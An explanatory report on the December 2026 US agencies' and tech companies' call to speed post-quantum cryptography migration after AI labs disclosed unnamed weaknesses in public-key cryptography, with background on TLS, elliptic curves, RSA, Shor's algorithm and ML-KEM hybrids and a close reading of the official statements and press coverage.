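# The December 2026 US call for faster post-quantum cryptography migration, and the AI findings behind it

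## The cryptography in use and its post-quantum replacements

On December 2, 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The three agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies endorsed the call in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Anthropic published. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries but did not name the affected algorithms.

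Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) replaces one part of the cryptography in use, called public-key cryptography. Ordinary encryption, such as the standard cipher AES, uses a single key that both sides must already hold. It scrambles nearly all the data, but it offers no way to get the key to a stranger. Public-key cryptography solves that problem with a pair of keys, one public and one private, which can also let a stranger prove who they are. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create and, as far as is publicly known, very hard to solve.

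### One web connection

When a browser opens a bank's website, it communicates with the bank's server using TLS, the protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies its current form. The browser's first message contains a random number, a list of the algorithms it supports and a "key share", a public value computed from a new secret number. The server replies with its own key share. Each side uses the key shares to compute the same secret, then encrypts everything that follows with keys derived from that secret. This process, called key exchange, keeps the traffic secret.

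The browser now has a private connection, but it hasn't yet confirmed that the bank is at the other end. To show that it is, the server sends a certificate, a small file that ties the bank's web address to a public key. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that checks such claims, has digitally signed the file, and the browser comes with a list of the CAs it trusts. Because anyone can copy a certificate, the server must also show that it holds the matching private key, which it does by signing all the messages exchanged up to that point. The browser checks this signature using the public key in the certificate and continues if it is valid.

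The keys differ in how long they last and in what an attacker gains by breaking them. A key share serves one connection, and Rescorla notes that the 2026 revision forbids reusing it. A website's certificate lasts weeks or months, and a certificate authority's top-level key lasts many years. An attacker who works out the secret behind a key share can read only that connection. One who works out the private key behind a certificate can pose as that website until the certificate expires or browsers stop accepting it, and an attacker with an authority's private key can pose as nearly any website. If each attack costs millions of dollars, an attacker gets far more for the money by breaking an authority's key than by breaking a key share.

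### The hard problems under elliptic curves and RSA

Key exchange lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret, even if an eavesdropper sees every message between them. The oldest published method, Diffie–Hellman, does this by raising numbers to powers. In a small example, the arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that only remainders after division by 17 count, and the base, 3, is public.

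- The browser picks a secret exponent, 7, and sends the remainder of 3^7, which is 11.
- The server picks 10 and sends the remainder of 3^10, which is 8.
- The browser raises 8 to the power 7 and gets 15. The server raises 11 to the power 10 and also gets 15, because both of them have computed 3^70.

The eavesdropper has seen 17, 3, 11 and 8. To compute the shared secret, 15, she needs the exponent that produced 11 or the one that produced 8. Finding such an exponent is the discrete logarithm problem. She can try every exponent with numbers this small, but that is infeasible when the modulus is hundreds of digits long.

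Elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC) runs the same exchange using points on an elliptic curve, which is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 7, where x and y are remainders modulo a very large prime. Adding two points by a set rule gives a third point on the curve. The private key is a number a, and the public key is the point A = aG, the sum of a copies of a fixed public point G. The browser sends aG, the server sends bG, where b is the server's private key, and both can compute abG. Computing aG from a is quick because repeated doubling takes only a few hundred additions, even when a has 78 digits. Finding a from A is the discrete logarithm problem for that curve.

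The same pair of keys can also be used for signatures. Someone who knows a can produce a signature that anyone can check against A, so someone who recovers a from A can sign anything in the owner's name. Solving the discrete logarithm problem on a curve would therefore break both key exchange and signatures that use that curve.

The most widely used curves have primes of about 256 bits, so they are called "256-bit curves". The main ones are P-256, a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard; Curve25519, which many web connections use for key exchange; and secp256k1, the Bitcoin curve with the equation above. P-384 is a larger NIST curve.

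RSA is older and relies on the difficulty of factoring. The owner of an RSA key multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product. Anyone can check a signature with the product, but making one requires a private exponent. That exponent is easy to calculate from the two primes, and nobody has published a general way to get it that is easier than finding them. Browsers also used to exchange keys with RSA, by choosing a secret and encrypting it to the server's long-term RSA key. TLS 1.3 dropped that method, as Rescorla records, and kept RSA only for signatures. An up-to-date connection therefore usually uses an elliptic curve as part of its key exchange, and may use either a curve or RSA for signatures.

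Nobody has proved that factoring or discrete logarithms are hard. The reason to trust them is that many able people have spent decades looking for a fast method and have not published one. This is good evidence, but it is limited to the people who looked and the tools they had.

### Bits of security, and what "broken" means

Cryptographers compare systems by how much work the best attack takes, measured in bits on a logarithmic scale. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is that a system has x bits of security if attacking it takes as much computation as finding an x-bit AES key by trying every possible key. That takes about 2^x operations, so each extra bit doubles the work.

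A 256-bit curve does not have 256 bits of security. It has about 128, because the attacker has a much better option than trying every possible private key. Say the public key is A = aG and the attacker wants a. She picks pairs of random numbers u and v, computes the point uG + vA for each pair, and waits for two pairs to land on the same point. When that happens she has

uG + vA = u′G + v′A,

so u + va and u′ + v′a must agree modulo n, the number of points that multiples of G can reach. She solves for the private key:

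a = (u − u′) / (v′ − v) modulo n.

With n possible points, the attacker can expect the first coincidence after roughly the square root of n tries. For the same reason, two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday, although the year has 365 days. An N-bit curve has about 2^N points, so the attack takes about 2^(N/2) steps. For a 256-bit curve, that is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine performing a billion billion steps every second would need about eleven trillion years. By the same rule, P-384 gives 192 bits of security.

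This square-root attack relies only on the fact that points on an elliptic curve can be added, and mathematicians have proved that no method restricted to such additions can be essentially faster. A faster attack has to exploit some other property of the numbers or curves involved. Mathematicians found such shortcuts long ago for factoring and for discrete logarithms in the kind of arithmetic used in the example with 17, which is why an RSA key needs about 3,072 bits to give the same 128 bits of security. Some families of curves have shortcuts too, and the standards avoid them. Nobody has published a shortcut for the curves in common use that comes close to weakening them significantly. This is why ECC keys can be short, but it also means that a new shortcut would directly reduce ECC's security, because the keys have little spare length to compensate.

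Suppose someone did find one, and the best attack on a 256-bit curve fell from 2^128 steps to 2^100 (an illustrative figure). Cryptographers would call the curve broken, even though the imaginary machine above would still need forty thousand years for each key. As Cook explains, professionals use the word to mean that a system gives less security than its users believed, not necessarily that anyone can now read the traffic. They use it this way because the 128-bit figure measured only how good the best known attack was, not how hard the problem is, and once one improvement exists others may follow. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes the trade's phrase "attacks only get better"; he is a cryptography engineer, and he was writing about systems that he thinks may still be sound.

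### Quantum computers, recorded traffic and forged signatures

Until this December, the main reason to replace RSA and ECC was the threat of attack by quantum computers, which compute with quantum states instead of ordinary bits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described an algorithm that would let such a machine solve both factoring and discrete logarithms quickly. It works by turning each problem into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, we can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Half of that length is 2, and 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For numbers of the size used in practice, an ordinary computer cannot find the pattern's length in any reasonable time, but a large quantum computer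 could. The discrete logarithm problem has the same kind of repeating pattern, including on elliptic curves.

Longer keys are not an adequate defense against Shor's algorithm. Doubling the length of an elliptic-curve key squares the work needed for the square-root attack, but multiplies the work needed for Shor's algorithm by only about eight. RSA and ECC are still protected because no one is known to have a quantum computer large and reliable enough to break them. In its summary of a June presidential order on the subject, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), citing NIST, said that adversaries cannot yet crack today's encryption but may gain from storing encrypted data.

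An attacker could record a connection now and decrypt it in ten years because the recording contains both key shares, aG and bG, along with all the encrypted data. The browser and the server discard a and b when they finish, which protects old conversations if a thief later steals the server's long-term key. It doesn't protect them against someone who can compute a from aG, because that person can then compute abG and every key the connection used. Engineers call this attack "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA (2026) states as fact that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. The threat matters most for information that must stay secret for many years, such as medical records or the names of informants, and less for a password that its owner changes next month.

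This argument also applies to classical attacks, which run on ordinary computers. *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, 2026) allows for "some other cryptanalytic breakthrough" as a cause of the same damage. A classical attack would decrypt old recordings too, and the attacker would not have to wait for new hardware.

A browser checks the bank's signature once, during the connection, and then acts on the result, so someone who learns to forge that signature in 2036 cannot insert herself into a conversation that ended in 2026. As Stebila and colleagues put it, "session authentication cannot be retroactively broken." A forger needs a working attack while someone still accepts the old kind of signature. Engineers therefore moved key exchange to post-quantum algorithms first and left signatures for later. Valsorda still puts confidentiality first, but after the December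 announcements he wrote that authentication too had gone "from a later thing to a now thing".

People rely on some signatures for much longer than a web connection lasts. A car or a router may check the signature on its software updates with a public key built into its chip at the factory. The NSA warns that such keys can be difficult or impossible to change after purchase. A forger still needs an attack that works while the key is in use, but the key stays in use for the whole life of the device.

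### ML-KEM, ML-DSA and hybrids

NIST began a public process to choose replacements in 2016. It received 82 candidate algorithms and, after three rounds of analysis, selected the first four for standardisation (NIST, *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard*, 2024). The two resulting standards relevant to this report are ML-KEM, for key exchange, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures.

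ML-KEM replaces the elliptic-curve key shares with a slightly less symmetrical exchange. The browser generates a fresh key pair and sends the public key to the server. The server uses that key to produce a secret and a ciphertext, and sends back only the ciphertext. The browser then uses its private key to recover the same secret from the ciphertext. To learn the secret, an eavesdropper would have to solve large systems of linear equations with small random errors added, which is a lattice problem. ML-DSA is also based on lattices, and its signatures would go into certificates and into the server's proof that it holds the matching private key.

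Shor's algorithm does not work on these equations, and no one has published another quantum algorithm that solves them efficiently. NIST writes only that experts believe ML-KEM to be secure, and it plans to re-examine the standard every five years. This trust is of the same kind as the trust that factoring is hard for classical computers, but it is more recent. Stebila and colleagues point out that many post-quantum algorithms have not been studied as deeply as RSA and elliptic curves.

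That is the argument for hybrid key exchange, in which the two sides run an old method and a new one together. Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, define three such pairings, of which the widely deployed one has the ungainly name X25519MLKEM768. It joins key exchange on Curve25519 (X25519) to the middle-sized version of ML-KEM:

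1. The browser sends an ML-KEM public key and a Curve25519 key share, one straight after the other in a single field.
2. The server sends back an ML-KEM ciphertext and a Curve25519 share of its own.
3. Each side now holds two secrets of 32 bytes. It places them end to end, ML-KEM's first, and feeds the 64 bytes into the function that derives the connection's keys.

An attacker who has only one half cannot compute the output of that function, so she must break both the elliptic-curve method and ML-KEM to read the traffic. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that a faulty random number generator used for both halves can undermine both. They also caution that the scheme's security depends on details of TLS, and that engineers should not assume it is secure in other protocols.

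A hybrid protects the key exchange but not the signatures. Many connections that use X25519MLKEM768 still rely on a certificate with a P-256 or RSA key. A recording of such a connection stays unreadable even if someone breaks elliptic curves later. But someone who could break P-256 today could forge the server's signature, intercept the connection, pose as the victim's bank and complete a valid post-quantum key exchange with the victim. Preventing this requires ML-DSA, or at least a signature scheme that has not been broken, and browsers that reject the weaker signatures. Hybrids also give no protection when the software on either side is too old to support them. The two sides then normally fall back to the elliptic-curve exchange alone, and anyone who later breaks the curve can read a recording of the connection.

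### The four agencies

ONCD, a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, leads the national migration with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) under an executive order that the White House summarised in *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) requires federal agencies to send both offices their plans.

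The NSA gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects American systems. Its authority covers "national security systems", which are mainly classified and military networks, and it publishes the lists of algorithms those systems may use. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* gives the NSA's director the title of National Manager for these systems.

CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, while it offers help and advice to the private owners of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

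NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes the standards. It says they apply to federal agencies and contractors that run systems for them, but not to national security systems, and that private organisations are free to adopt them. None of the four has ordered browser makers or banks that don't run government systems to change their cryptography.

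## What the US government said

The US government published two texts about the disclosures on Wednesday, December 2. ONCD, the NSA and CISA signed a joint statement, which the NSA posted on its website. The NSA also issued a separate notice, along with a technical guidance document. Both texts are short press releases with no mathematics.

### "Super Intelligence"

The agencies use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI. The Trump administration applies the term to AI of every kind, though researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to adopt "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

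"SI companies" are therefore firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and "SI advances" are improvements in their models. In their joint statement, the agencies call the newest of these models "frontier" models, the industry's usual term for the most capable current models. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, put "AI" in brackets where the officials had written "SI". Anyone who took "SI" literally might have thought the government was also announcing that machines smarter than people existed.

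### The joint statement, claim by claim

The agencies begin by saying that American frontier models have solved some very complex, previously open problems in mathematics, and that this ability has "real implications" for cryptographic systems. That inference is reasonable, because nobody has proved that the problems public-key cryptography relies on are hard, and a model that is good at finding new mathematics might find a fast way to solve them. But the argument is only about ability, and a model could prove many famous theorems without getting any closer to a fast way of computing discrete logarithms.

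The opening was also easy to misread that week, when rumors were circulating that AI was close to settling P versus NP (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). This is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If the answer were yes, and the proof came with a practical method, public-key cryptography would fail altogether. The agencies do not name this or any other problem in their remarks on mathematics.

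The agencies' central claim is that AI companies in the United States have reported findings that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They refer to "companies" and "discoveries", so they mean more than one firm. "Currently in use" doesn't specify which systems are affected, and could include the post-quantum standards, since many browsers already use ML-KEM in hybrid key exchange. "Impact the security" is vaguer still. It could describe a method that recovered private keys on a laptop, or one that cut a 256-bit curve from 128 bits of security to 120, which would still require too much computation to use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, noted that officials did not say anyone had broken current encryption.

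The NSA notice has nearly the same sentence but adds that the companies had worked with the government to "responsibly disclose" the discoveries. In computer security, responsible disclosure means privately telling the people who can fix a flaw, and giving them time to do so, before publishing it. The phrase suggests that at least some of the work was still unpublished, though this was unconfirmed as of December 2. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the agency had not said whether the disclosures went beyond discoveries already public.

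The reassurance follows directly. The agencies' "current assessment", which they reached "in consultation with these technology companies", is that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. Most people would take this to mean that the threat is neither immediate nor widespread. Strictly, it denies only that the threat is both at once, and that would be true in several quite different situations:

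- Nobody can use the discoveries in practice, and nobody will be able to for a long time.
- An attack would eventually affect a great many systems, but it isn't ready yet.
- An attack already works, but each key costs so much to break that an attacker could afford only a few.

The last of these would be serious, because a few keys, such as those of certificate authorities, protect a very large number of connections. The agencies probably did not mean this. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI denied that their discoveries posed an immediate threat, and Caputo and colleagues' paraphrase of the denial does not include the words "and widespread". But the agencies' wording does not exclude the possibility, and they gave no cost estimate that would.

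The agencies end the passage with the call to upgrade, writing that industry and government must work together to improve digital infrastructure and cybersecurity "expeditiously". Their reason is the rapid development of AI, so the argument is as much about what models may find next as about what they have already found. Shortly afterward, they refer to the "inevitable widespread use" of AI capabilities, including by criminals and foreign adversaries. This is the best argument in either text for hurrying. If an American model found a weakness in 2026, models built by others will probably be able to find it later, even if the American company keeps it secret.

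### What the agencies promised, and what they left out

The joint statement is a press release that requires nothing of anyone, and its promises are general. The administration says it is bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, chip makers and critical infrastructure operators, and "substantially increasing its engagement" with the country's leading companies. It says those companies are responsible for providing secure services. It also says it has accelerated post-quantum migration since Executive Order 14412 in June, but not by how much.

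The omissions matter more, because they cover nearly everything an engineer would need to know.

The agencies do not name any algorithms in the joint statement, so a company that uses both RSA and P-256 cannot tell from it which to replace first, or whether both are affected.

They do not say whether the discoveries allow a classical or a quantum attack. A quantum attack, such as an improvement on Shor's algorithm, could not be run until a suitable quantum computer exists, while a classical attack would require only enough conventional computing power.

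They do not give the number of operations an attack would take or its cost in dollars. This is probably the most important gap, because a classical attack on a 256-bit curve that takes 2^110 steps is only of academic interest, while one that takes 2^70 steps is within reach of a large company or a government.

They also name no company, so for three days the public had no official way to tell whether the warning was about the lattice papers, the only recent AI work on cryptography that most people had heard of. Anthropic had published those papers on Monday, November 30, two days before the warning. The papers describe a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

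In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) found two reasons in the official texts to doubt the connection. The NSA referred to "companies", while the lattice papers came only from Anthropic, and the NSA's technical guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. The second reason is stronger, because the NSA would probably not have told operators of classified networks to adopt lattice cryptography faster if it had been alarmed about it. On December 4, Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the panic was about unreleased findings, not the published papers, which outside cryptographers did not consider a threat to cryptography in use.

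### Whether the NSA notice contradicts the joint statement

In its own notice, the NSA writes that the disclosed discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", present "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". It advises an "immediate transition". The notice omits the joint statement's reassurance that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA thus seemed to be raising an alarm on the same day it signed that statement.

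| | Joint statement | NSA notice |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | ONCD, NSA and CISA | NSA |
| Intended readers | Industry and government in general | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems |
| Source of the threat | Recent advances in AI | The disclosed discoveries and quantum computing together |
| Seriousness | Not "immediate and widespread" | "Significant" |
| Requested action | Upgrade "expeditiously" | "Immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography |

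Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, took this as a real disagreement. The headline summary says the government sees no immediate threat, "but its own NSA disagrees", and Kobie writes that American security agencies could not agree on whether AI threatens encryption. But the NSA signed both texts, so it would have to disagree with itself for Kobie to be right. This is possible, because agencies do sign compromises, but the wording of the two texts doesn't require that reading.

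In the notice, "immediate" describes the action operators should take. The threat itself is in the future, since adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read "once the capabilities become available", and organisations should act "before outdated systems can be exploited". Both phrases imply that the capability doesn't exist yet, as far as the NSA will say publicly. The notice also counts quantum computing as part of the threat, while the reassurance in the joint statement covers only advances in AI. A threat can be significant without being immediate, and quantum computing and AI together can pose a greater threat than AI alone.

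The same attack can justify both texts. Suppose, for illustration, that a practical attack on today's key exchange is 15 years away. If a military network sends a message today that must stay secret for 25 years, an adversary who records it can read it ten years too early, and nothing the operators do later will change that. Converting the network next year would protect only the messages sent after that. Each year of delay adds another year of exposed traffic, so the operators have good reason to hurry. A shopper who sends a one-time login code today can carry on as before, because the code expires within minutes.

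The NSA warns that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection could stay vulnerable permanently and need costly replacement. Otto points out that the notice appeared 30 days before January 1, when new purchases for national security systems must start using quantum-resistant algorithms. A buyer who signed a contract in December could therefore have locked in the older cryptography just before the rule took effect. The NSA had a reason to write urgently to these buyers that month even without the AI findings.

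The British government made the same distinction in a single statement. Otto quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that organisations with sensitive data or critical systems should speed up their migration, and as recommending "a measured approach" for most users.

The difference in audience only partly explains the difference between the two texts. The NSA addresses its advice to the national security community, but it describes the problem as one for "nearly every other facet of modern technology". A hospital administrator who read the notice would have had little reason to think it was meant for somebody else. The two texts are compatible mainly because they refer to different time scales. The NSA could have prevented most of the trouble by repeating in its notice the reassurance it had just signed.

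### How reporters handled the two texts

The two releases were easy to confuse because the NSA had put its name to both and they had almost the same sentence about the disclosures. In an article on December 2, Otto quoted the joint statement's denial of an immediate and widespread threat, then introduced the "significant threat" line from the NSA notice with "the release reads". A reader would naturally assume that both quotes came from one document, which would seem to contradict itself within a few sentences. Otto also presented the NSA's push as a response to Anthropic's lattice papers.

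If the warning was about the lattice papers, the government was urging everyone to move faster to the algorithms that an AI had just weakened. Kobie noticed this problem and pointed out that Anthropic's announcement concerned the replacement algorithms, not existing encryption. But officials had not said what the other discoveries were, so Kobie could not say what the warning was about.

Geller opened by writing that, according to the government, frontier models were "getting closer to cracking the encryption that underpins all of modern life". The agencies had made the weaker claim that some discoveries affected some cryptography. Geller's headline is calmer than the opening, and according to the summary under it, experts found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

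Matishak and Martin only partly distinguished the NSA notice from the joint statement. They explained that the NSA was separately addressing the operators of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks, but their opening attributed two phrases from the NSA notice to all three agencies. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) distinguished the two texts and attributed the reassurance to the joint statement alone. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) led with the companies' support and attributed the news of the disclosures to the NSA.

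Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, also treated the texts as separate. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" and that he was "fairly surprised" to see it. His surprise suggests that the warning was more than a routine reminder, since the NSA had been promoting post-quantum cryptography for years. The mention of discoveries by AI companies was new.

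### The administration's attempt to calm the reaction

By Saturday, December 5, the administration was trying to undo the effect of its announcement. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen sharply. Caputo and colleagues describe a "chaotic rollout" in which seemingly mixed messages had left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. That day, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. The White House shared their statement on X, along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA and leads the president's AI task force.

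An unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues, "The world is not ending." The official said that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not need to hoard food. The official added that terrible scenarios became even less likely as long as companies and the government worked together.

In the passages that Caputo and colleagues quote, Clayton called it "critical" that frontier AI companies act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments they signed in September. He described their cooperation with the government as essential to national security and to America's commercial leadership. The quoted passages do not mention algorithms, costs or types of attack.

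The technical information released that day came from the companies, which said that the weaknesses were mathematical and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. The White House endorsed their statement by sharing it, and so indirectly answered the question of whether the warning had been about lattices. The government had not answered that question in the joint statement or the NSA notice.

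### How much weight official statements can bear

The official texts are good evidence that the disclosures took place. Three agencies signed a claim that the companies could have contradicted, and Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed it three days later. The texts are also good evidence that the government took the matter seriously enough to act in public, even though doing so caused some confusion and a fall in the markets.

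The statements are much weaker evidence of how serious the discoveries are. An agency may play a weakness down to prevent panic or avoid giving foreign codebreakers a hint, or play it up because it has spent years urging slow-moving organisations to migrate. Outsiders can't correct for either motive because the claims are too vague to test. Many different findings would make it true that discoveries "impact the security of some cryptography". Soghoian notes that many cryptographers also distrust the NSA in particular, although he judges that it had been the most useful source of technical information in the affair.

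The companies do not provide an independent check either. The agencies consulted them in making the assessment, and the companies said publicly on December 5 that they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". Their agreement that there is no immediate threat is therefore closer to one opinion than to two. It is an informed opinion, since both sides have seen the work. An assessment from an independent cryptographer who had read the findings would add more than another joint statement.

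The official account also omits much of what reporters have since described. The agencies wrote that the companies had made their disclosures "recently". *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private talks to the summer and reports that the administration asked the labs to pause this line of work. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who say the NSA is considering sweeping limits on such research. Neither report names its sources. If they are right, officials were more worried in private than the joint statement's language of partnership suggests, though perhaps mainly about what the models might find next. VandeHei also writes that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, which may partly explain why two texts it released on the same day were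 so hard to reconcile.

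## What the technology companies said

On the evening of December 2, eight technology companies endorsed the government's call in a two-sentence statement with no technical information. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI published a longer statement about the undisclosed findings, which their own researchers had made.

### The eight-company statement

In a two-sentence statement, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle wrote that they "strongly support" the government's guidance. They described it as urging organisations to adopt the algorithms in NIST's post-quantum standards and to speed up the move "as soon as possible". They also said they were working to help organisations and governments make the change "across the internet". Anthropic and OpenAI posted the statement in identical words.

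The eight companies can do much to speed up the migration themselves, because together they make the most widely used browsers and phone operating systems and run several of the largest cloud services. When a browser and a cloud provider both add a new key exchange, millions of people start using it without noticing. But the companies promised no dates or products in their joint text, and most had already been working on post-quantum cryptography for years.

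The companies' two sentences also did not mention AI or any discovery. The word "guidance" links to the joint statement by ONCD, the NSA and CISA, so the companies endorsed the text that contained the reassurance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, wrote instead that they had backed the NSA's sterner call to national security systems.

By signing this text, a company agreed with its advice, but it could do so without having examined the findings. Apple or Oracle, for example, could have signed because of quantum computers alone. Two of the signatories had made the discoveries, and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said publicly that his company had received a briefing. Readers can't tell from the text what the other five knew.

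Anthropic's signature is the most informative because the company had published the lattice papers two days earlier and still urged everyone to adopt NIST's standards as soon as possible. If Anthropic had thought the attack in those papers could soon become practical, it would have been giving advice that it believed endangered everyone's traffic, including its own.

### When they issued it, and how many signed

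Paoletto and Soghoian date the eight-company statement to December 2, while some other accounts give December 3. December 2 is correct, at least in American time. Anthropic and OpenAI both dated their copies December 2, a Wednesday. Anthropic last edited its page at 03:17 Universal Time on December 3, which was 10:17 pm on December 2 in Washington. Kelvin Chan wrote in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), that the statement went up on social media late on Wednesday. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *US Tech Companies Tell Organizations To Migrate To Advanced Encryption ASAP* (2026), also described it as a late-night call issued on Wednesday.

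The later date is probably because it was already Thursday in Europe when the statement appeared, and because Google dated its own version December 3. By then Oreskovic (2026) had reported the news in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*, which Fortune published at 2:48 am Eastern time.

Both published copies of the call list eight signatories, and *Tech Giants Back Push To ‘Accelerate’ Post-Quantum Encryption Shift* (Alspach, 2026) names the same eight companies. *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning* (Eddy, 2026) and *'Do Not Ignore This'* (Kanchwala) count nine. TechTarget filed Eddy's article under CrowdStrike, a security company that did not sign, which may explain the ninth.

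### What individual companies added

Each of the eight companies published the statement on its own website, according to B.T.'s *Verdens største tech-selskaber bag fælles sikkerhedsadvarsel* (2026), a Danish news report. Three also made comments of their own.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made the most concrete promise. On the morning of December 3, it moved its deadline for becoming "fully post-quantum" from 2029 to 2027, citing "AI-accelerated research" (Cloudflare, 2026). "Fully" presumably covers signatures as well as key exchange. If so, the company has at most thirteen months to finish migrating signatures, which engineers had left for later.

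Google had brought its migration target forward to 2029 earlier in 2026, and *Moving to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), a post from its cloud business for corporate customers, leaves that date unchanged. The post tells customers that there is "no immediate crisis" and that a complete migration may take years, so they should start with their most critical systems. Adkins (2026) wrote in *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* that Google had championed the transition since 2015.

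In the same post, Google attributes the new urgency to progress in "human and agentic cryptanalysis", meaning code-breaking research by people and by AI agents. Besides hybrids, Google recommends cryptographic agility, which means building systems so that engineers can swap one algorithm for another without redesigning everything around it. It also recommends key rotation, or replacing keys regularly. Rotation helps when each key takes a lot of work to break, since the attacker has to start again after every change. The advice would therefore fit an attack that is possible but takes a lot of work, but rotation is also ordinary good practice, and Google may have recommended it only for that reason.

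CJ Moses, a senior security executive at Amazon, said in an interview for *‘The time to act is now’* (Kelly, 2026) that organisations should not "drag any further", because such transitions take time. Moses gave no date for Amazon's own systems in the remarks quoted. The article presented the agencies as erring on the side of caution after Anthropic's lattice research, a connection that Anthropic and OpenAI denied two days later.

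### What the two labs confirmed

Anthropic and OpenAI published a five-paragraph statement on Saturday, December 5. They began by writing that "in recent months" their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. This wording makes it very unlikely that the affected cryptography is an obscure cipher in old equipment, a possibility the agencies had left open by referring only to cryptography "currently in use".

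The labs did not say whether "separately" means they found the same weakness or different ones. If they found the same one, a second team needed at most a few months to repeat the discovery, and a third could do so too. If they found different ones, the internet's cryptography has at least two unpublished flaws.

The labs also credited the discoveries to "researchers", whereas Constantin wrote that the models had found the flaws. The difference matters because an attacker could repeat the work more easily with a model that needs only a question than with one that needs weeks of guidance from an expert cryptographer. The labs did not describe how they had divided the work between people and models. They said they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial models as well as their internal ones, to stop them from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, which suggests they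 think models already on sale might be of some use to an attacker.

The next claim is that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". Many security flaws are mistakes in a particular program, such as a faulty random number generator, and the vendor can fix them with an update. With a mathematical weakness, users have to adopt longer keys, if the weakness is mild enough for that to work, or change to another algorithm. Because the weaknesses have always existed, someone might have found them earlier. If they affect key exchange, they also affect encrypted traffic that an adversary has already recorded.

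The labs did not name an algorithm, but they recommended moving to the post-quantum standards, which they wrote rest on different mathematics without these weaknesses. Those standards replace only public-key methods, so moving to them would not help if the weakness were in AES. The findings therefore almost certainly concern public-key cryptography, which in practice means RSA, elliptic curves or the original form of Diffie–Hellman. The labs' wording does not favor any one of these.

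It also leaves open whether the attack is classical or quantum. The phrase "underlying mathematics" fits both, and post-quantum algorithms would be the right response to either a faster classical method or a version of Shor's algorithm that ran on a smaller quantum computer.

The labs wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". This is firmer than the agencies' denial because it leaves out the word "widespread". But a suspicious reader could see a new loophole in "to the public", since an attack too expensive to use against anyone except governments or banks might not count as a threat to the public. The labs probably chose the phrase for a general audience, but they gave no number of operations and no cost, so readers cannot check the claim.

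The labs also wrote that the government had "referred to these discoveries" on December 2, with a link to the NSA notice, and that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. This ended most of the confusion of the previous days. The two sets of findings had been easy to confuse because, in the Associated Press report, Chan described the lattice results a few lines after the government's warning and added that Anthropic had obtained them with unreleased Claude models. The undisclosed findings turned out to have been obtained with unreleased Claude models as well.

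The labs' confirmation does not rule out a report from a third company. The agencies' word "companies" could refer to the two labs alone, but neither the agencies nor the labs said that no one else had reported anything.

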